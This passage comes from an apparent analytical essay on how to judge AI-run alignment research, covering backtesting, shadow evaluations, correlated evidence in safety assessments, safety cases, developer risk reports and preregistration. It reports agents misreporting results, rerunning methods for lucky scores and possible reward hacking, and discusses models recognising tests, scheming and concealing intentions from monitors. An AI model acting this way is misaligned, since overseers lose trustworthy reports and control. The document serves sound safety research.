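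The ranking shows which ideas readers still value after the initial excitement passes. The written reviews can be more informative, because a reviewer can explain which claim failed or how a post changed later work. The reviews would be useful as worked examples for training or testing judges.

But a post can rank highly in the vote because it is well written or introduced a useful term, even if its main prediction was wrong. Alignment posts also compete with posts on other subjects. The voters belong to the same community that first read the posts, so they may share its blind spots. A year can also be too short to judge a post. The vote on 2023's posts ended before DeepMind reported its results on SAEs, so voters lacked much of the evidence that later changed researchers' minds. Repeating the vote after five years would show how stable these judgements are.

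### Backtesting on finished projects

Backtesting means giving a judge or an agent a problem whose outcome the evaluators know but the system being tested does not. For example, an evaluator could describe DeepMind's experiment, without the results, to a model whose training data ends in 2024 and ask how likely the SAE probe was to beat the linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

One way to score a forecast is to square its difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the SAE probe won and 0 if it lost. The probe lost, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

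Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments of this kind but report no results. Besides having agents continue a finished project from its notes, they suggest having non-experts try to solve already-solved problems with help from agents. Evaluators could organise the teams differently and see which reach the correct result. This would test a whole review process, including the humans in it.

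A backtest needs many projects. A judge that guesses at random has a 25% chance of getting at least 12 of 20 yes-or-no outcomes right, but only about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 of 100 right. Alignment is a young field and may not have 100 finished projects with clear, independent outcomes. Five papers on SAE probes, for instance, are closer to one independent outcome than to five.

Leakage of the outcome is another problem. The training data of a 2026 model probably includes the negative results on SAEs, and an older model could find them if it had web access. A project's notes can also reveal the outcome, since a team that spent six months on an idea presumably found it worthwhile. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, which makes more finished projects usable as tests. But an older model's score is only indirect evidence about the current models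 that developers want to use.

### Agents on unpublished questions

One way to avoid leakage is to use unpublished research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its usual input.

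Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed each agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well, fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. They began with hypotheses that the authors found reasonable, but abandoned their best ideas after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect the change in the data, failed, and argued that no detector of this kind could work, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

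The agents also received AI reviews of their drafts, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. Their own AI reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round, but this is little evidence of good judgement because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

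They found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught all five identified cases of a helper agent misreporting a result. Most of the failures were errors of research judgement, which a check for fabricated data would not have found.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They saw similar failures when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they plan to test newer models on more papers.

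A shadow evaluation also provides only partial hindsight, because the human papers were new and nobody knew whether their conclusions would last. Returning to both sets of papers in a few years would show whether the authors were right to reject the agents' work.

### Is the field settled enough to have standards?

Some people think alignment is too unsettled to have standards for judging research. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that a mature science has a paradigm, which includes shared examples of good problems and good solutions. Alignment researchers don't agree on what would count as solving alignment, so a standard written now might only record the assumptions of whoever wrote it. The SAE case gives this view some support, because hundreds of people entered a field whose measures of success turned out to be poor.

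The opposing view, close to Carlsmith's, is that the experimental part of alignment already works like normal science. The SAE case also supports this view. Researchers stated a hypothesis, compared the method they favoured with a simple alternative, and published the result when their method did worse. DeepMind changed its priorities about a year and a half after Anthropic's announcement, which is quick for a science to correct itself.

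The second view seems right for narrow claims. Experiments largely settled whether current SAE features were the best way to detect harmful intent, and similar tests could become acceptance standards now. The experiments did not settle whether models have a set of "true" concepts to find, or whether interpretability will be needed for safety.

Hindsight is least useful for methods meant for systems that don't exist yet. A method for detecting scheming in a superhuman AI could fail on today's models because they have nothing similar to detect, or it could work on today's models but fail on later ones. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted the effects of the most important scientific breakthroughs. A standard that required early practical success might therefore reject some of the best theoretical work. For such research, reviewers could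 record what a method should achieve on each new generation of models, so that they can check its progress before the system it is meant for exists.

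## How should many accepted results be combined?

A developer deciding whether to deploy a model needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming, and a single paper rarely provides one. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. It can be badly wrong even if every paper it draws on meets its acceptance standard, because the papers may all rely on the same mistaken assumption. If the model will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people can judge that research well enough to assess the next model.

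### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Their example has no numbers, but adding simple ones shows how much a shared assumption matters. Suppose the chance that the model is scheming starts at 50%, and the model then passes ten tests, one reported in each paper. An honest model always passes these tests, while a scheming model passes each one half the time.

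If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all of them with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Bayes' rule then gives

P(scheming) = (0.5 × 1/1,024) / (0.5 × 1/1,024 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/1,025 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose all ten tests assume that the model can't tell when it is being tested. There is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case even a scheming model passes everything. Its probability of passing all ten becomes

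0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.101

and the estimate becomes

P(scheming) = (0.5 × 0.101) / (0.5 × 0.101 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9.2%

That is more than 90 times the first answer, although every paper reported its own result correctly. More papers of the same kind barely help:

| Tests passed | Estimate if independent | Estimate with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
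| 100 | almost 0 | 9.1% |

A different kind of evidence helps much more than another test that relies on the same assumption. An eleventh test that doesn't rely on it would cut the estimate from 9.2% to 4.8%. An experiment that reduced the chance of the assumption being false from 10% to 1% would cut the estimate to 1.1%. If five of the ten tests had relied on one assumption and five on another, each with a separate 10% chance of being false, the estimate would have been 1.6%.

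A standard for single papers could require each paper to list the assumptions its conclusion depends on. Whoever writes the safety assessment could then more easily group the papers by assumption and see which conclusions would fail if a shared assumption were false.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Some correlation comes from the agents, because copies of one model share weights and training data, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases. The last source Bowkis and colleagues identify is the research process itself, since papers share methods, concepts and assumptions. Their example is a set of papers that all rely on the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a language model can play.

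It is easy to notice when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Other links between papers are harder to find, and checking papers two at a time can miss them entirely. Suppose three papers each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and there are four equally likely possibilities: only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. If one paper is found to be wrong, each of the others still has a 50% chance of being wrong. But all three are wrong 25% of the time, twice as often as if their errors were independent.

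Results can also become correlated suddenly. If a new model learned gradient hacking (influencing its own training), every paper that had ruled this out would fail together, and an assessment that still treated those papers as independent would be overconfident.

One could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers and base the assessment on those. This would leave fewer links to model, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

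### Why splitting up the question isn't enough

Debate splits a claim into smaller ones. Combining the answers is simple when the argument is deductive, because the conclusion follows if every step is true. In a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities, and combining them requires knowing how they depend on each other.

In the worked example, a careful judge could allow for the 10% chance that a single test's assumption is false and correctly conclude that a scheming model would pass that test 55% of the time. Even if the judge got all ten of these estimates right, multiplying them would give an overall estimate of about 0.25%, when the right answer is 9.2%.

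If a debater pointed out that the tests share an assumption, the judge could correct for it. But two copies of the same model might both overlook the assumption, and the judge would also have to decide how likely the assumption is to be false. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods of this kind aren't suitable for evaluating safety assessments.

### Safety cases and belief networks

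Engineers have long had to combine many pieces of evidence into one decision, and they often do it with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A typical safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence.

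Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a stricter version. They had seen safety arguments of this type work well for traditional systems but flounder on autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Authors of an Assurance 2.0 case build it from a few standard parts, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) illustrates with the claim "The train is safe". Here is how they might apply to a language model:

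| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not sabotage research |
| Evidence | Logs of 500 tests in which it could have done so and didn't |
| Argument | A model that passes up these chances will pass up real ones |
| Side claim | The tests resemble real research work |
| Defeater | The model may have recognised the tests |

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. It can rebut a claim, as a log of real sabotage would, or undercut the evidence for it, as the defeater in the table does. Bloomfield and Rushby want people who write a safety case to search for defeaters and record them, because writers tend to look for evidence that supports their case. A written record also helps readers see which claims are correlated. If "the model may have recognised the tests" appears under six claims, those claims are probably not independent.

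To work out how much a list of defeaters should change the estimate, some safety engineers use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram with an arrow from each uncertain statement to the statements whose probability depends on it. For the ten tests, "the model is scheming" and "the shared assumption is false" would each have an arrow to every result. Someone has to enter how likely each result is under every combination of those two statements being true or false, and software can then calculate the 9.2%.

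If nobody had thought of the shared assumption, the diagram would omit it and the same software would return 0.1%. Networks can also become unmanageable. A result that depends on ten yes-or-no statements may need 1,024 probabilities, most of which would be guesses.

### How far to trust the numbers

Safety engineers disagree about whether such numbers mean much. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about cyber misuse, acknowledges "significant doubt" among practitioners that anyone can reliably put an absolute probability on a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2024 that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. An older proposal, *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), uses belief theory, which lets an assessor leave part of the probability unassigned to represent ignorance. It then uses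 a belief network to carry the result through the argument. This method records a guess more honestly, but the assessor still needs a basis for the guess.

The worked example supports the doubters. The final estimate is 1.1% if the chance of a false assumption is 1%, and 23% if that chance is 30%. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on a number that none of the ten papers measured.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* defends using the numbers more modestly, to make comparisons. Adding a test that doesn't rely on the shared assumption cuts the estimate roughly in half whether the chance of a false assumption is 1%, 10% or 30%. A developer could use a network to decide which experiment to run next without believing its final probability. Deciding whether to deploy is harder because it depends on the absolute level of risk.

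### What developers do now

Anthropic mostly combines evidence in words in its published 2026 risk reports. Its February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". In its outside review, METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when deciding whether to release the model.

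METR was harsher about another February document, which argued that the risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development was very low. METR said in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not think the document adequately supported this conclusion, and it cited significant problems with the rigour of the overall argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a more explicit structure. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment that nobody has detected, and that affects a model's behaviour across the board, is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it:

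| Source of evidence | Chance of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

The main claim is stronger than any of the four lines of evidence, so it depends on how independent they are. For illustration, suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each line of evidence starts from even odds. Four independent lines would bring the estimate down to about 2%. If all four rested on the same information, it would stay at about 20%. The actual degree of independence is probably somewhere between these two cases. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken both the new alignment tests and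 the experience with earlier models. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may share blind spots with the models under assessment.

Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's October review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their agreement is therefore more a check on Anthropic's reasoning than a second source of evidence, because anything missing from the report would also be missing from their review.

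On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover training but not deployment.

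Parts of the proposal resemble Assurance 2.0. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the group that wrote the safety case must look for weaknesses in it and write a dissent that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond before senior leaders review the case. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause every affected run at once. This is a sensible response to correlated risk, since one flaw may undermine the safety cases for several runs.

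In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praises the list but worries about relying on a list of risks. He doesn't think that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. If each layer missed a dangerous action 10% of the time, four independent layers would all miss it once in 10,000. If two of them always failed together, all four would miss it once in 1,000. For example, a model that conceals its intentions might well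 get past both the alignment tests and a monitor that reads its reasoning.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation, is about to examine a similar set of claims at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If a model can subvert its safeguards without revealing its reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence that it hasn't tried.

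### Compressing the research

Bowkis and colleagues propose another way to keep the evidence manageable, which they call compactification. An agent would periodically write a few new research outputs that capture the findings of a large collection of papers. Human reviewers would check these instead of the whole collection, and the safety assessment would have fewer correlated pieces of evidence to combine.

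Evaluators would score the result by giving it to a separate agent and asking that agent to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Suppose the agent predicts 60 of 100 conclusions correctly without the result and 85 after reading it. The score would be the improvement of 25, since the agent could predict the other 60 without help. Developers could also train agents to raise this score.

Training on it would encourage reward hacking. An agent could do very well by listing the 100 conclusions without evidence a reviewer could check. It might also learn to write in ways that another copy of the same model understands better than people do. Evaluators could make both harder by using a different company's model for the predictions, having some humans make predictions too, and including new experiments whose results the first agent hasn't seen.

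The score also rewards agreement with the original papers, whether or not they are right. If all 100 rely on a false assumption, a perfect compactification would lead the second agent to the same 100 false conclusions. The method could still help if the assumption were easier to notice in five papers than in 100, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Researchers could test whether compactification hides shared errors by planting a false assumption across a set of papers, for example by using the same mislabelled dataset in 40 of 100. One group of reviewers would read the compactification and another would spend the same time on the originals. If the first group found the mislabelled dataset less often, compactification would be hiding the errors that matter most to a safety assessment.

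Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing whether agents can forecast correlated events. Elections would work well because polls in different states often err in the same direction. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning each of two states. An agent that treats the results as independent will put the chance of winning both at 49%, but the true chance could be as high as 70% if the same polling error would decide both. Evaluators could use several hundred such pairs to check whether an agent's joint forecasts match how often both events happen. An agent that did badly would be a poor choice to write a safety assessment, but a good result wouldn't be enough to qualify it. Alignment papers have no long record of past results to learn from, so the agent would still have to show that it can find the links between them.

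## What does fixing the criteria before the results achieve?

A safety assessment that combines many papers depends on each paper reporting its tests fairly. A passed test is much weaker evidence if the researcher ran 20 tests and reported only the one that worked. In several sciences, researchers try to prevent this by committing to a question and an analysis before they see any results.

### Why the number of attempts matters

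Researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If an agent tries a useless training method on 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Choosing the criteria after seeing the results can make most findings in a literature wrong. Suppose agents have 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, and a test detects a working idea 80% of the time but also passes a useless one 5% of the time. If they test each idea once, they will report 80 real findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of the findings will be wrong. If they test each idea in 20 ways and report the best result, almost all the working ideas will pass, but so will about 577 useless ones, and about 85% of the findings will be wrong.

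A reader who knows there were 20 tests can correct for them by dividing the 5% threshold by 20. With a threshold of 0.25% for each test, the chance of any false alarm falls back to just under 5%. But if a paper describes only one test, the reader has no reason to make the correction.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) describes two habits that cause this problem. In p-hacking, researchers let the data guide decisions about the analysis, often until the result becomes significant. In HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", they find a pattern and then write as if a theory had predicted it. An AI agent could do both and still report every number accurately.

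### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration starts with a written plan. Suppose an agent wants to show that a training method makes a model less sycophantic. The plan gives the hypothesis, the model, the benchmark that will decide the question, the number of training runs and the statistical test. The agent posts the plan in a public, timestamped registry before training the model. In its paper, the agent reports the planned test whatever the outcome and labels any other findings as exploratory.

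In a registered report, reviewers also read the plan before the study begins, while the authors can still add a better control or a larger sample. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper. According to the Center for Open Science, the journal can't then reject the paper because of its results. It can still reject the paper if the authors don't follow the plan, fail its quality checks or can't report the work clearly.

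The promise addresses selective publication, which ordinary preregistration does not prevent. A journal can still reject a preregistered study because its result is disappointing, or the authors may never submit it. Readers would then see mostly successes, even if every published study had followed its plan.

### Fewer positive results

If early commitment stops researchers from choosing flattering results, positive results should become rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main thing a trial sets out to measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 did. All of the later trials,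 but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in about half of the trials, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

This is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin say it doesn't show causation. Every trial after the cutoff had registered, so they can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. They found that the share of trials using a placebo had barely changed, which rules out one rival explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their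 first funding before the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Most of them probably registered partway through, though perhaps before anyone had analysed the results.

The evidence from psychology has a similar weakness. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, using the first hypothesis in each. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. But researchers had chosen which format to use, and they may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, such as someone else's surprising finding. Those hypotheses would fail more often in either format.

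Van den Akker and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison. They matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years, and left out registered reports. This time there was no difference in positive results. Here are these comparisons, along with one from *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, which covers research linking brain measures to psychological traits:

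| Studies | Positive without early commitment | Positive with it |
|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials | 57% | 8% |
| Psychology, registered reports | 96% | 44% |
| Psychology, matched preregistered studies | 68% | 69% |
| Brain studies | 97% | 81% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because their definitions of "positive" differ. Scheel and colleagues looked at one hypothesis per paper, while van den Akker and colleagues counted many results, including minor ones, which probably explains why the share of positive results in their ordinary papers is so much lower. Only 26 of the 515 brain studies mentioned a preregistration.

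Still, posting a plan plausibly does less than having reviewers approve it and a journal promise to publish the outcome. Preregistration did seem to have other benefits. In the matched studies, the median sample was 216 people with preregistration and 116 without, although that may be because researchers who preregister are more careful.

Parapsychology is an unusual test because most scientists would expect honest research on psychic powers to find almost nothing. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, note that the field used an early form of registered reports long before mainstream psychology did. Those reports contained fewer significant results than the field's ordinary articles.

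### How often researchers depart from their plans

A plan has little effect if nobody compares it with the published paper. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) gives the example of a trial whose registered primary outcome was how well patients could see after six months. The published paper instead reported how many had become short-sighted over three years. Replacing a registered outcome with another is called outcome switching.

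*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report their planned outcomes and declare any changes. Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the guidelines. They correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying so. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58. The journals published 23, and two of them rejected every letter they received.

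Other audits found the same problem. The 2023 review pooled earlier audits and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Many of the audits didn't record whether researchers had disclosed the change, so some of these discrepancies may be harmless. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* reported a more worrying result, that 60 of 124 registered studies switched outcomes and only two explained why. Among the switches whose direction could be determined, 77% favoured a significant result.

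Vague plans make it easier to switch outcomes. Only 30 of those 124 studies fully specified their primary outcome, including how and when to measure it and how to summarise it for each group. The prediction "The model will become more honest" is equally vague, because an agent could satisfy it with any of a dozen benchmarks. An acceptance standard should therefore require the plan to name one.

Checking is also slow. Goldacre and colleagues spent one to seven hours checking each trial. Giving reviewers more information may not be enough. The 2023 review mentions a trial in which sending peer reviewers details of each study's registration did not reduce discrepancies.

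### Does commitment get in the way of discovery?

A common objection is that researchers learn things during a study that they couldn't have planned for. One journal's editors told the COMPare team that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* goes further and argues that preregistration neither guarantees statistical rigour nor is necessary for it. Following a faulty plan gives a faulty answer, and a researcher may still analyse the data correctly without having registered a plan.

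Both points are right, but they only count against treating a plan as binding, and defenders of plans don't require that. Goldacre and colleagues classed an outcome as correctly reported if the authors had changed it and said so. Van den Akker and colleagues departed from their own preregistration after realising it made their comparison unfair. They explained the change, reported the result both ways and got the same answer. Readers can judge a change like this because it is disclosed.

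An agent can also explore first and commit to a test afterward. Suppose it notices that a training method makes a model more honest only when the model is answering in French. Nobody would have predicted this, and the agent may have looked at dozens of other patterns before finding it. The agent can write this down as a hypothesis, fix a test, and run the test on new prompts with a newly trained model. If the pattern was a fluke, it will pass only about 5% of the time.

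A psychologist would have to recruit new participants to run a new experiment, which could take months. An agent working on a small model may need less than an hour. Fixing the criteria in advance is therefore easier in much of automated alignment research than in the fields that invented the practice. It remains difficult for a training run that a developer can afford only once.

Researchers may still hide changes if they expect to be punished for them. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 17% of those who had preregistered a study said they had encountered the problem of deviations reducing a study's credibility. A standard that automatically rejected any paper with a declared change would give agents the same reason to hide changes.

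### Writing the test before the program

Programmers who use test-first development make a similar commitment. They write a small test, check that it fails, and then write just enough code to pass it. For a function that calculates performance gap recovered, the test could require a result of 0.75 when the teacher's score is 60, the student's score is 75 and the ceiling is 80. The programmer can't later decide that whatever the function returns is correct.

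Studies differ on whether writing tests before code produces better software. *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development* (Nagappan et al., 2008) followed four teams at Microsoft and IBM that did this. Their products had 40% to 90% fewer defects for their size than those of similar teams that didn't, but initial development took an estimated 15% to 35% longer. The teams weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them could partly explain the lower defect rates.

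Controlled experiments have been less encouraging. *An External Replication on the Effects of Test-driven Development* (Fucci et al., 2016) repeated an earlier experiment that had found no benefit. Twenty-one graduate students wrote some programs test-first and others test-last, and the analysts didn't know which was which. The study found no significant difference in quality, productivity or testing effort, though one this small could miss a modest effect. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci et al., 2017) studied 39 professionals and found that working in short, steady steps was associated with better results, while whether they wrote the tests or the code first hardly mattered.

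This is only weak evidence about research. The order probably matters more in research than in programming, because a statistical test loses much of its value if the researcher chose it after looking at the data, while a good software test still catches the bug if it is written after the code. The finding about short steps may carry over, since an agent that tests one change at a time can more easily tell which one helped.

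### Machine learning's experiments with preregistration

Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration at a few workshops, including one at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019 and others at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted a proposal with a method and an experimental plan but no results. Reviewers judged the proposal, and if they accepted it, the authors could run the experiments and report what happened, good or bad. The workshops showed that reviewers could judge a machine learning paper without its results. Because the workshops had no comparison group, they can't show whether the resulting papers were more reliable.

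Cheating at preregistration is easy in machine learning because some experiments take only hours. A researcher with a small model could run one in the morning and register its result as a prediction that afternoon. A heart trial takes years, so a plan dated before it began can't contain its results.

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which agents trained alignment failures out of small models, mostly closed this loophole. Before training a model, an agent had to write a "mini-paper" that explained and justified its method, with at least five references. The agent also had to describe the training objective, data and settings, and declare any outside models or benchmark data it used. The system then froze the text. An agent could get an official score only by sending its model to a separate evaluator, which rejected any method that hadn't been approved.

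The AI monitor that compared the mini-paper with the code rejected a method if the code differed materially from the paper's description, or if the paper left out a detail a reader would need to repeat the work. Approval applied only to that exact code, so an agent that edited it had to apply again. When the result arrived, the system published it with the original text.

The monitor was a much stronger check than medical journals managed. It examined every method before anyone knew the score, while Goldacre and colleagues had to find discrepancies after publication and then persuade editors to correct them. But the monitor was also an AI model and could have missed discrepancies.

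Freezing the paper before the method is scored stops an agent from inventing a reason for its success afterwards. If an agent claims that training a model to stand by its answers will reduce sycophancy, and the score rises, readers know that the explanation came before that score. But the agent had already seen the scores of earlier methods, so its explanation may be partly based on them. A run of 150 mini-papers is therefore closer to a careful record of successive experiments than to 150 independent predictions.

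### What a frozen paper leaves open

An agent can freeze an honest mini-paper and then rerun the same method until it gets a high score by chance, as some did in this study. One described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The highest score will make the method look better than it is, even if the mini-paper describes the method perfectly. A plan can prevent this by fixing the number of runs and requiring the agent to report their average score.

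Freezing each paper also doesn't remove the problem of testing many methods. If 150 useless methods each have a 5% chance of appearing to work, about seven or eight will. The study's shared records help because agents posted their results where others could see them. A reader who knows there were 150 attempts can demand stronger evidence for the best-scoring method or test it again on new data. Readers of ordinary journals rarely know how many failed attempts preceded a published success.

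A bad measure of success stays bad when researchers commit to it early. In 2023 a team could have preregistered that its new sparse autoencoder would reconstruct a model's activity more accurately than the old one, run the planned test and reported the result honestly. The autoencoder might still have missed most of the features it was supposed to find, as Korznikov and colleagues later showed with synthetic data. A registered report, unlike a frozen file alone, would have let a reviewer see the plan and ask for a check on synthetic data before the team used any computing power.

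## Should standards be fixed now or developed with early AI researchers?

An agent can fix its plan for one experiment in advance because it can predict roughly what the experiment will involve. A standard for a whole field has to cover future papers by agents that don't exist yet. People could write the standard now and hold later agents to it, or develop it gradually as they see what early agents produce.

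### The case for fixing standards now

The argument for fixing standards now has three premises. Whoever produces research shouldn't also write the test for it. If an agent proposed a flawed metric, the flaw would carry over into all the later work that used the metric. And people will have little time to think about standards once agents produce papers in large numbers.

Choosing the test is a large advantage, as the first premise says, even for a researcher who doesn't mean to cheat. An agent that tries a useless training method on many benchmarks will probably find one where the method scores well, and could then propose that benchmark as the field's metric.

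But scientists design their own tests all the time, and agents don't always choose easy ones. In the backdoor experiment with the broken benchmark, the agents invented harder tests for themselves. So the premise supports a weaker rule, that an agent shouldn't have the final say over the test for its own work.

Even that rule is hard to follow completely. Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks that seem crisp involve many judgement calls. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model does. If humans fix only the metric, the agent still makes these decisions.

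Bowkis and colleagues expect flaws in agents' metrics to be harder to spot than flaws in human ones. This is plausible, but nobody has compared the two. Human metrics spread flaws too, as when researchers judged sparse autoencoders by how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity. Committing to a metric early helps only if the metric is good, because a bad metric's flaws become harder to remove once it is the standard.

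The shortage of time matters more when earlier work is harder to re-evaluate. The agents that trained alignment failures out of small models proposed 1,601 methods. If the researchers later found a mistake in a benchmark, a computer could rescore every model they had saved. Rereading 1,601 papers at eight hours each would take one reviewer more than six years of full-time work. This is a good reason to settle standards that rely on human reading before the papers arrive, although people also find those standards the hardest to write in advance.

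### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched as nine people who build products with language models graded a model's work. The model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other things in 100 tweets. Most participants chose their criteria first, with suggestions from an AI, and then marked outputs as good or bad.

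Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, started with the rule that everything the model listed must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the list be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before they judge any outputs.

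This is strong evidence that people leave things out of a first draft, but it's less clear that every change was an improvement. The two participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the bar to suit the model. The study had no independent right answer to check which was true. The same example could also support fixing standards early, because seeing an agent's output led its judges to accept more of it.

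The study was also small, and each session lasted about an hour. People who had worked on their criteria for weeks might have changed them less. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would prevent this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to a court, which never finishes interpreting its rules because new cases keep arriving.

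Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) found criteria drift again in a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten ordinary users and five language models to write criteria for judging AI answers to questions about nutrition or algebra. The people and models wrote one set after reading only the question, then revised it after reading three answers.

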